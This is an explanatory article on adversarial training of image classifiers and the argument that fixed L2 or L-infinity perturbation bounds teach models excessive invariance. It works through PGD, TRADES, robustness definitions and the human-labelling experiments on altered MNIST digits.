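# Adversarial training on inputs that people would label differently

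## How adversarial training labels the inputs it creates

Adversarial training trains machine learning models, most often image classifiers, to resist small changes designed to fool them. An algorithm alters each training image slightly, in the way that most harms the model's answer, and the model learns to give the altered image the original's label. Researchers first choose how to measure the distance between an altered image and its original, and set a perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), on how large that distance may be. Nobody inspects the altered images, so any that people would now put in a different class keep the wrong label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the usual distances cannot guarantee that altered images stay in their original class. The training can therefore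 produce excessive invariance, they argued, which is a tendency to keep an answer when the correct answer has changed.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a row of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each photograph as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Each photograph is therefore a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier divides that space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions of different classes meet.

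People also divide the same space into classes, but no one can write their division down. The class that people assign to an input is its human label. Many papers refer instead to an "oracle", which Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) define in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* as the decision process that generates the true labels for a task. For photographs, the oracle is usually a group of human annotators.

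A neural network learns by gradient descent. A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits the label, the gradient of the loss shows how each parameter affects it, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. If the parameters are held fixed instead, the gradient with respect to the pixels shows how to change the image to raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda to increase the loss of GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large ImageNet collection. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moved every value in that direction by the smallest step that 8-bit image storage can record. The picture looked unchanged to a person, but GoogLeNet now classified it as a gibbon (caption to the same picture in the survey *Adversarial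 Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

The altered panda is an adversarial example, and the network's mistake is a sensitivity error, meaning that its answer changes although the human label does not. The reverse mistake is an invariance error, in which the human label changes but the network gives the same answer as before.

Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the panda result to many small changes adding up in the weighted sums that a network computes from its inputs. If an image has n values, the weights have average magnitude m, and each value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, then the sum rises by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large in an image with many pixels even when ε is small.

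### Distances and the bound

Three distances are the most common in this literature. They can be compared on an image of four grey pixels whose values change from 100, 150, 200 and 50 to 104, 150, 197 and 50. The differences are 4, 0, −3 and 0.

- L0 counts the values that differ. Here it is 2.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the differences, add them and take the square root. Here it is √(16 + 9) = 5.
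- L-infinity (L∞) is the largest single difference. Here it is 4.

Wang and colleagues' table of earlier studies includes all three norms. Goodfellow and colleagues used L∞, Szegedy and colleagues used L2 in the 2013 paper that first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, and attacks that change only a few pixels use L0.

Researchers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0–255 to 0–1, so one brightness level becomes 1/255. An L∞ bound of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets each value rise or fall by at most eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph can change at the same time.

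An L2 bound instead limits the combined size of the changes to all values. Under a bound of 0.5, also standard for CIFAR-10, an alteration can move one value by half its range and leave the rest unchanged, or move all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each. Moving every value by the full eight levels that the L∞ bound allows would give an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. None of these calculations depends on what the picture shows.

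### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label, δ is the perturbation added to the image, θ stands for the model's parameters, L is the loss and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximisation is a search for the perturbation within the bound that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimisation is a search for parameters that keep this highest loss low on average.

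No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Goodfellow and his co-authors took a single step of size ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits Kurakin and colleagues with refining this by taking several smaller steps and clipping the result to the same ε. Mądry's group used the repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), from a random starting point. For CIFAR-10, they used a bound of eight levels and took seven steps of two levels each. One round on the four-pixel image would run as follows.

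The original values are 100, 150, 200, 50. Suppose the random start, somewhere within eight levels of the original, is 107, 145, 201, 50. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and keeps only the signs, say +, −, +, −. Each value moves two levels in the direction of its sign, which gives 109, 143, 203, 48. The first value is now nine levels above its original, so the projection lowers it to 108. The other three are still within eight levels of their originals, so they don't change. After seven such steps, the algorithm passes the resulting image to the model with the label y, computes the loss, and updates the parameters by ordinary gradient descent. On the next pass through the data, the same photograph gets a new random start and the model has changed, so the perturbation will usually be different.

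Training on these images may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst case changes whenever the parameters do. Mądry and colleagues justified the method with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. They acknowledged that real networks violate the theorem's conditions, since the networks have points where no derivative exists and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They relied instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

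Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced a well-known variant, TRADES, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a penalty for differences between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images.

### The inherited label

The loss term L(θ, x + δ, y) pairs the changed image x + δ with the label y that someone gave the original image x when the dataset was made. This copied label is the inherited label. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared adversarial training to a process in which a model asks for labels on new points, except that the human annotator is replaced by "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

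TRADES copies the label less directly. The label y appears only in the loss on the clean image. The penalty compares two predictions and uses no label, which is why Zhang and colleagues could suggest computing it on unlabelled images too. The effect is still much the same, because once the model has learned to predict y for the clean image, the penalty pushes it to predict y for every image within the bound.

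Both versions assume that every perturbation within the bound preserves the label a person would give the input. Tramèr and colleagues state this assumption when they define adversarial examples, and then study what happens when some perturbations within the bound change that label.

Rare failures could have a disproportionate effect, because PGD searches the permitted region for inputs with high loss instead of sampling it at random. Suppose a permitted alteration turns a handwritten 3 into what any reader would call a 5, and the model correctly answers 5. Its loss is then high because the input has inherited the label "3", so the inner maximisation favours this input. The next parameter update then pushes the model away from the correct answer.

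Adversarial training copies the original input's label to the altered version because getting a new label can take too long. In some fields a machine can supply new labels. Wang's group describes research on malicious PDF files in which every altered file is opened in a virtual machine to check whether it still does harm. For photographs, people would have to label every perturbed image on every pass through the data, which would be far too slow.

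Whether the assumption is safe depends on the size of the bound. There is a good argument for it when perturbations are very small. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to differences below that precision. This argument does not cover changes of eight levels, or 8/255. They needed a different argument for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because they trained with a bound of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. They observed that an MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the digits after changes of that size.

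At the other extreme, where the bound exceeds 0.5, the assumption certainly fails. In response to an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at a bound of 0.7, Mądry's group pointed out that anyone who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. People would not assign a grey square to any class, but adversarial training at that bound would still label it a 3 in one update and an 8 in another.

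The bounds in common use lie between these cases, where neither argument is decisive, and researchers have chosen them largely by judgment. Mądry's group wanted the permitted set to capture "perceptual similarity" and took the L∞ distance as a natural starting point. They named better notions of similarity as an important direction for later work. They also tested their MNIST model against L2 perturbations of size 4.5 and remarked that changes of this size could confuse even a human.

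### How researchers measure robustness

Researchers usually report two figures for an adversarially trained classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images to which it still assigns the original label under every attack tried within the bound. Checking all permitted perturbations is computationally intractable, so robust accuracy depends on the attacks used, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

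Inflated claims of robustness were common before 2020. To address them, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that maximise different losses and adjust the step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation bound and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. AutoAttack was applied to more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

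*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of the same name that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The leaderboard fixes the bounds at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for L∞ on ImageNet. AutoAttack runs several attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

The scores of adversarially trained models have risen considerably. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry's group had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, a weaker test than AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models in the RobustBench catalogue. Of the 98 tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

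All these robust accuracy figures rest on the same assumption as the training, that the perturbation doesn't change the label people would give the image. AutoAttack compares the model's answer on a perturbed image with the original label and counts any difference as a failure. If the perturbation has changed the human label, a model that gives the new label is marked wrong, while a model that makes an invariance error by keeping the old one is marked right. Croce and colleagues say they use thresholds from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout the permitted set, but AutoAttack cannot check whether it does. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that adversarial examples in general are not machine-checkable, because an algorithm can only search for high loss and a person has to judge whether the result still looks like the original class.

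Zhang's group constructed a small example to illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into bands of width ε and assigned alternate bands to two classes, so that every point has a point of the other class within ε of it. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere is wrong on half of the clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is 50% because its answer never changes. When the weight on the TRADES penalty is large enough, training favours the constant classifier. If the bands represent human labels, though, the perfect classifier's answers that are counted as robustness failures are all correct. Real photographs need not resemble this line, but if some did, neither the training objective nor the robust accuracy score would reveal it.

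### Two senses of poisoning

In computer security, data poisoning is an attack in which someone with access to the training data inserts or alters examples, perhaps by giving them false labels, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that serves the attacker. Defenders control where the data come from and look for examples that do not belong.

Adversarial training can "poison" its own data without an outside attacker. The original photographs may be sound and their labels correct, but the training procedure changes an image enough that people would label it differently, then teaches the model the original label, which is now wrong. The adversary in the objective is an algorithm that the trainer runs on purpose, within a bound that the trainer chose.

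PGD creates the mislabelled images during training, using the current model, and replaces them on the next pass, so an audit of the dataset would not find them. To catch them, the trainer would have to save a sample of perturbed images during training and ask people to label them. Better control over the source of the data would not help either. The number of wrong labels depends on the distance metric, the bound, and how close each training image lies to a place where human labels change, and the trainer directly controls only the first two.

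## The argument that an ill-fitting distance teaches the wrong boundary

A few wrong labels usually do little harm to a classifier, because training averages over many thousands of images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training has a more systematic problem. Distances such as L2 and L∞ do not follow the boundaries that people draw between classes, so a model that learns to give the same label to everything within a fixed distance of an image will also give that label to some images that people would label differently. The same five researchers, with Tramèr as lead author, developed the argument fully in 2020.

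### The two errors, defined

Here f(x) is the model's answer on an input x, and O(x) is the human label. Tramèr and colleagues allow O(x) = ⊥ for inputs that people would not put in any class. Let x be an image that the model gets right, so that f(x) = O(x), and let x* be another input within distance ε of x.

- x* is a sensitivity error if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x).
- x* is an invariance error if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is not ⊥.

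Under the condition on ⊥, a model makes an invariance error only if the altered image becomes a recognisable member of another class, so calling a grey smear a 3 does not count.

Jacobsen's group first defined invariance errors with no limit on distance. Tramèr's group added a limit because without one there is a trivial solution. Given an image of an 8, any unaltered digit that the model misclassifies as an 8 would count. Some researchers still study the large-distance version. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) covers attacks that move an image far from the original without changing the model's answer, and it lists as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against them.

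A model can make one of these errors without the other. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything never makes a sensitivity error, but it makes an invariance error wherever altering a correctly classified input changes the label people would give it. In a linear model, the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most the matrix stretches any direction, controls sensitivity. Invariance depends on the smallest singular value and on the directions that the matrix maps to zero. These quantities can vary independently, so classifiers in general don't have to trade one error for the other.

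Jacobsen's group also built a classifier that makes both errors on an artificial task that Gilmer and colleagues proposed in 2018. The task is to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures how far a point lies from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, and it is right on nearly all test points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates. If those coordinates start at zero, a move of 0.83 is enough, since 1² + 0.83² ≈ 1.3². The classifier still labels the point "inner", which is an invariance error. The attacker can also start on the outer sphere and shift length from the other coordinates into the ignored ones. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier's label changes to "inner", which is a sensitivity error. Attacks that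 search only for sensitivity errors fail on every point of the inner sphere, so anyone who ran only those would conclude that the model was safe there.

### A worked example on a line

How far training can safely move an image depends on how near the image lies to a change of human label. Tramèr's group define the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation of an image x with label y as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

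Suppose that inputs are single numbers, and that people label numbers below 0.5 "A" and all others "B". The training set has two points, 0.3 with label A and 0.9 with label B. Then ε* is 0.2 at the point 0.3 and just over 0.4 at the point 0.9. Ordinary training allows any boundary between the two points.

With a bound of 0.15, adversarial training teaches the model to label inputs from 0.15 to 0.45 as A and inputs from 0.75 to 1.05 as B. All of these labels are correct. The training also helps by ruling out wrong boundaries that ordinary training would have accepted, those between 0.3 and 0.45 and between 0.75 and 0.9. The model can still learn the human boundary at 0.5.

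With a bound of 0.25, the model learns to answer A from 0.05 to 0.55 and B from 0.65 to 1.15. People label inputs from 0.5 to 0.55 as B, but the model trains on them as A, and nothing in the data contradicts this. A model with its boundary at 0.6 fits every perturbed input and has a robust accuracy of 100%. A model with its boundary at 0.5, like people's, has a robust accuracy of only 50%, because the attack can move 0.3 to 0.52, where the model correctly answers B but is scored as wrong. Ordinary training might also have put the boundary at 0.6, but it would not have ruled out 0.5.

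With a bound of 0.35, the range for A runs up to 0.65 and the range for B runs down to 0.55. Inputs between 0.55 and 0.65 now receive both labels, and no model can match both. For any input in this overlap, let p be the probability that the model gives to B. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log(1 − p) when the label is A and −log p when it is B. The sum of these two losses is at least 2 log 2, which it reaches at p = 1/2. A model that outputs 50% for every input therefore has the lowest possible total adversarial loss on these two training points.

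At a bound of 0.25, the boundary has moved, but the training loss still falls to zero, so it doesn't reveal the error. At 0.35, the objective assigns both labels to some inputs, and the trainer can see the conflict because the loss stops falling. The inputs from 0.5 to 0.55 still get only the wrong label. Adding data can create a similar conflict at the smaller bound, making the problem visible there too. For example, if someone adds a training point at 0.52 with label B, its range at a bound of 0.25 runs from 0.27 to 0.77 and overlaps the range for A.

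If the data are dense enough, only a model that gives every input the same label can meet the requirement. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues pointed out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) that when the permitted regions around the data points join into one connected region, no model can keep each point's original label throughout its region unless all the points have the same label. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the same point about requiring labels to be constant around every point of a connected input space. On the line, training points spaced a hundredth apart would force a single label at any bound above 0.005. Real image collections are far sparser than that, so a moved boundary is the more likely harm in practice, and it is also harder to notice.

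### Why no single bound removes both errors

Tramèr's group call a distance aligned with human labels if every input x is closer to all inputs that share its human label than to any input with a different one. If this fails for even one x, the distance is misaligned.

Suppose the distance is misaligned around an image x. Then a label-changing input x₂ lies at distance ε*(x) from x, and another input x₁, which people label the same as x, lies farther away. If the bound is at or below ε*(x), training at x does not cover x₁, so the model may still misclassify it, which is a sensitivity error. If the bound is above ε*(x), x₂ falls inside the permitted region. A model that gives the same answer throughout that region must give x₂ the label of x, which is an invariance error.

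A bound that is too small allows sensitivity errors but doesn't guarantee them, because the model may still generalise correctly beyond it. A bound that is too large guarantees an invariance error, but only for images on which the training succeeds. If the model's prediction still changes within the bound, the new prediction may match the label people would give.

ε* also varies from image to image. On the line, a bound of 0.25 is too large for the point 0.3 but well within the limit for the point 0.9. A trainer who uses one bound for a whole dataset must set it below the smallest ε* to avoid wrong labels, and so gives up protection that most of the other images could have had.

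The definition of alignment is so strict that even plain distance on the line fails it, because 0.45, an A, is nearer to 0.55, a B, than to 0.1, another A. Any ordinary distance will fail like this where two classes touch, so misalignment alone does not show that a particular bound does harm.

For photographs, though, the failure extends beyond borderline cases. Tramèr and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change with an L2 size of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was imperceptible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but an L2 bound cannot distinguish the two changes. They argued that the same will happen in any dataset with small objects, since a small L2 change is enough to cover one up. Both changes are much larger than those used in training. An L∞ bound of 4/255, the RobustBench setting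 for ImageNet, allows an L2 distance of at most about 6 on a 224 × 224-pixel image.

### What a perfectly aligned distance would require

One remedy is to find a better distance, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a perfectly aligned one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

With an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels every input correctly from one stored example per class. Suppose it stores one labelled photograph each of a cat, a dog and a truck, and gives each new image the label of the nearest photograph. If the new image shows a dog, the stored dog is the nearest by the definition of alignment, because it is the only stored photograph with the same human label.

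Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, in which two inputs are at distance 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 otherwise. But anyone who already had this distance would not need to train a classifier.

Wang and colleagues anticipated a similar objection in 2016. They proposed measuring the difference between two inputs in the feature space that people use for the task, where the background pixels around a handwritten 0 would not matter. They conceded that someone might reply that machine learning would be unnecessary if anyone could model human judgment that easily. They answered that, for image classification, neuroscience at least describes how the visual system re-represents images in successive stages.

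The lemma applies only to a distance that is right for every pair of inputs. Training just requires a distance and a bound such that no label-changing input falls within the bound of a training image, and even L∞ meets that requirement if the bound is small enough. The lemma also does not rule out imperfect distances that still fit human judgment better than L2 does, as learned perceptual distances are meant to.

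A trainer can also vary the bound from input to input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes an ideal classifier with a separate robustness region around each input, as large as it can be without any loss of accuracy. Accuracy is judged against the Bayes optimal classifier, which has the lowest error rate possible on the data. The regions are larger for inputs farther from the boundary with another class.

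### How an over-robust model can still score well

Tramèr's group gave two reasons why adversarial training could move boundaries to the wrong place without lowering test accuracy.

The test images may never fall where the boundary is wrong. A model can fit its training data at a bound ε only if no two training images with different labels lie within ε of each other, a condition MNIST easily meets. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. On the line, the two training points are 0.6 apart and still conflict at a bound of 0.35, because their regions overlap once the gap is smaller than 2ε. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an endless supply of them might not include the in-between shapes on which the model and people disagree. Test images come from the same source as the training images, so the test set has the same gaps.

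The other reason is that datasets contain features which predict the label well, and resist large perturbations, but have little to do with how people classify. Tramèr and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial task. Each input has a true class z, equal to +1 or −1, and the following features:

- x₁ = z/2. People go by the sign of this feature alone.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
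- The d remaining features are noisy, and each has an average of only z/√d.

The number k controls how closely the other features track the class. In the real world, k is large. At k = 100, for instance, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. People who assemble a dataset leave out odd cases and standardise the rest, which can turn a weak predictor into a strong one. The researchers model this cleaning by setting k = 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time. They suspected that the number of bright pixels works like this on MNIST. It should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it is a fairly good one, and it withstands L∞ changes of 0.4.

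A classifier that uses only x₁ agrees with people on every input. At a bound of 0.4, no attack can push x₁ from 0.5 to below zero, so the classifier's robust accuracy is 100%, slightly higher than that of a classifier that uses only x₂. At a bound of 0.99, an attack can always do this, and the x₁ classifier's robust accuracy drops to zero. The x₂ classifier still has 99% robust accuracy, because a feature that starts at 1 and moves by at most 0.99 keeps its sign. Adversarial training at that bound would therefore favour the x₂ classifier, and so would any robust accuracy score.

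The human label can flip when x₁ moves by more than 0.5. For example, if an input has x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1, moving x₁ to −0.4 makes people assign the other class, but the x₂ classifier gives the same answer. For any input, an attacker with a budget of 0.99 can choose the sign of x₁ so that people disagree with the x₂ classifier, so a model with 99% robust accuracy never agrees with people under this attack.

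These percentages leave out the small share of wrong labels that Tramèr's group included so that a model could not simply recover the human rule from the data. If 1% of labels were wrong, the x₂ classifier would score about 98%.

Ordinary training on the same data makes the opposite error. The most accurate classifier uses every feature, including the faint ones. With d = 10,000, each faint feature averages only 0.01 in size, but together they have a substantial effect on the classifier's answer. An attacker who shifts all of them by a few hundredths can reverse that answer without changing the human label. Both kinds of error can thus come from features that predict the label better in the dataset than in the world. If the designer knows that x₂ and the faint features are irrelevant, randomising them during training forces the model to rely on x₁.

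Jacobsen and colleagues gave a simpler example of over-robustness. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. This step removes most L∞ perturbations, so the classifier is highly robust, but the step can also turn a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person into the same image.

The artificial task proves that a model can have high robust accuracy and still disagree completely with people about inputs inside the bound. However, its bound of 0.99 is almost twice ε*, and the researchers chose the features to produce the effect. Whether real datasets contain such features is an empirical question, and Tramèr's group reported that MNIST does at the large bounds commonly used for it.

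### Scoring against the human label at the perturbed point

One reply is that the conflict comes from the usual definition of robustness and that a better definition removes it. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted existing definitions by what they compare with the model's answer at the perturbed input x*. Some use f(x), the model's answer on the original input. Others use O(x), the label inherited from the original, as standard adversarial training does. Diochnos and colleagues favoured O(x*), the label people would give the perturbed input. All three definitions agree if people give the same label to all nearby inputs and the model is right on the originals. Diochnos and colleagues considered this a fair assumption for images that look alike to people, but not in general.

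Gourdeau and colleagues took the same side, objecting that even the correct labelling rule can fail under the inherited-label definition. In their strongest example, inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether certain positions contain an odd or an even number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, and the correct rule changes its answer to match. The definition counts that change as an error, so the rule's robust accuracy is zero.

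Wang and colleagues, and later Suggala, Prasad and colleagues in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), proposed an intermediate definition that keeps the original label as the standard but counts only label-preserving perturbations. The table shows how much the choice of definition matters in the line example at a bound of 0.25. It gives the share of the two training points on which an attack succeeds.

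| What counts as a failure | Boundary at 0.5, where people have it | Boundary at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The answer differs from the inherited label | 50% | 0% |
| The answer differs from the original label after a label-preserving perturbation | 0% | 0% |
| The answer differs from the human label of the perturbed input | 0% | 50% |

The usual definition favours the wrong boundary because it penalises a model for correctly changing its prediction when the human label changes. Counting only label-preserving perturbations removes this penalty but adds none for invariance errors, where the model keeps its prediction even though the human label has changed, so both boundaries score the same. Comparing the prediction with the human label of the perturbed input counts both kinds of error, and it is the only one of the three definitions that favours the human boundary.

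Suggala's group proved that accuracy and robustness do not conflict under their definition if the human labels are themselves Bayes optimal. Any classifier that minimises ordinary error plus any multiple of their adversarial error is then Bayes optimal too. They also showed that the usual definition is harmless if the best classifier's answer never changes within ε of any point in the data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) contains a similar result, that ordinary and adversarial training share their best solution, given unlimited data, if labels are constant within the permitted region. Where no optimal classifier meets their condition, Suggala and colleagues showed that training with a large enough weight on the usual adversarial term no longer produces the most accurate classifier.

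They tested this on two squares of side 2 in the plane, with a gap of 2 between them. In each square, 70% of the points belong to a majority class, so no classifier can get below 30% error. The best boundary runs down the middle of the gap, 1 unit from each square. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 points reached 30% error for every bound up to 1. For larger bounds, the error rose when the adversarial term had a heavy weight.

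This narrows the argument of Jacobsen's and Tramèr's groups without refuting it. In these idealised conditions, adversarial training does no harm as long as labels don't change within the bound, but Suggala and colleagues left open whether this holds for CIFAR-10 and MNIST at the usual settings. Their work also gives no reason to return to ordinary training. They proved that when data vary in only some of their dimensions, gradient descent can reach zero ordinary error and still leave the model vulnerable to small attacks on at least 95% of inputs. The random starting weights remain in the directions where the data never vary, and an attacker can exploit them.

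### Why the true-label objective is hard to train on

Computing a loss against O(x*) requires knowing O(x*), but a dataset contains labels only for the original images. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets this definition aside because one typically cannot measure it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have studied this definition much less than the version with constant labels.

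Existing labels may also not determine the right answer. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the data are bit strings whose first two bits are always equal. The true rule might be "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit". Both rules fit every example, however many the learner sees, but flipping either bit makes them disagree. Whatever the learner chooses, it will on average make an error within one bit flip of at least half of the inputs.

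Asking for more labels has limited benefit. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies a learner that can ask for the true label of any point near a training example. Even for a very simple family of rules, where the answer is yes when certain bits are all 1, the total number of examples and questions needed grows exponentially with the number of bits an attacker may flip. The learner can succeed if it can instead ask whether its current rule is right everywhere within a given radius of an example, and receive a counterexample when it is not. But if that radius is smaller than the attacker's, robust learning is still impossible for many families of rules without assumptions about the data. No human annotator could answer such a question for a photograph, because it covers every image within the radius. Even single inputs can be hard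 to label. The paper cites a 1992 study of handwritten characters in which the inputs an algorithm chose for labelling often looked meaningless to the people labelling them.

One could instead estimate where human labels change. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) defines a loss that requires the model to give the same label around an input x only as far as a Bayes optimal classifier does. That classifier is unknown, so the loss cannot be computed directly from a sample, and the paper proposes an approximation.

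In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed SCORE, an objective that compares the model's label probabilities at each perturbed input with the true probabilities at that same input. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 samples, the model trained with SCORE matched the true probabilities almost exactly, while the usual adversarial loss moved the model away from them. But the researchers had made up the true probabilities themselves and could supply them to the algorithm. For real images, gradient descent on SCORE would require estimating how the true label probabilities change as the pixels change, and the group found its estimates too noisy to use.

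They fell back on a bound. Let R be the usual adversarial error and S the true-label error, both measured with a proper distance between probabilities. Let C be the largest change in the true label probabilities within the permitted region, averaged over the data. Then

|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C

The line example at a bound of 0.25 fits this exactly. The human label changes within reach of one of the two training points, so C = 0.5. With the boundary at 0.5, R is 0.5 and S is 0. With the boundary at 0.6, R is 0, so by the inequality S must be 0.5. Lowering the usual error R therefore lowers the true-label error S at first, but once R falls below C, S rises again. In a one-dimensional simulation where C was about 0.12, Pang's group saw the true-label error fall for roughly the first 100 training steps and then rise while the usual error was still falling.

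On this basis, Pang and colleagues replaced the standard loss in existing methods with squared error, and their models were among the top entries on RobustBench in 2022. That ranking relies on inherited labels, so it does not measure whether the models came closer to human labels inside the bound. Pang and colleagues expected C to be larger for more complex datasets, but they could not compute it precisely for real images, so a trainer cannot tell when the usual error has fallen below C.

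## Tests of excessive invariance in trained models

To test whether adversarial training makes models excessively invariant, researchers need images that lie within a model's perturbation bound but that people put in a different class. Ordinary attacks look for perturbations that change the model's answer, so they don't produce such images. Tramèr and colleagues made them from MNIST digits, asked people to label them, and counted how often each model agreed with their labels. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large perturbations. Many researchers considered robustness on it nearly solved.

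### Turning one digit into another

The attack produces a single set of images for all the models under test, because human labels are expensive to collect. It doesn't use the models to make the images.

Suppose the starting image is an 8. The algorithm takes the training images of every other digit, drops the 20% that are least typical, and makes many variants of the rest by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels (the images are 28 pixels across), shearing them up to 20% and resizing them up to 50%. Small changes of this kind rarely alter which digit a person reads. The algorithm then picks the variant closest to the 8 under the chosen distance measure. In the researchers' illustration this is a 3, which shares most of its strokes with an 8.

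For L0, which counts changed pixels, the algorithm marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range. It groups them into clusters and tries copying every combination of clusters, so three clusters give eight candidates. It doesn't copy every differing pixel because many of the differences have nothing to do with being a 3. A generative model scores how plausible each candidate is as an example of its class, so people don't have to inspect them all. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

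The L∞ bound limits each pixel separately, so the algorithm does not need to choose which pixels to change. It moves every pixel as far towards the target image as the bound permits. It also uses only pairs of source and target digits that had proved convincing, so a 1, for example, always becomes a 7 or a 4.

Tramèr's group made 100 images for L0 and 100 for each of two L∞ bounds, 0.3 and 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty evaluators then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack on an image counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new digit.

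### How often people changed their answer

The evaluators were reliable. All of them agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. On the altered images, the human label changed at these rates:

| Alteration | Human label changed |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
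| L∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automated rates may be slightly too high. For L0, the 2020 paper reports 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, for a total of 107. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues reported 48, 34 and 18 under the same 70% rule, for a total of 100. They also counted 14 changed labels for L∞ at 0.3, although they list 21% in their table. The published percentages probably include images where a new digit was the most common answer but fell short of 70%.

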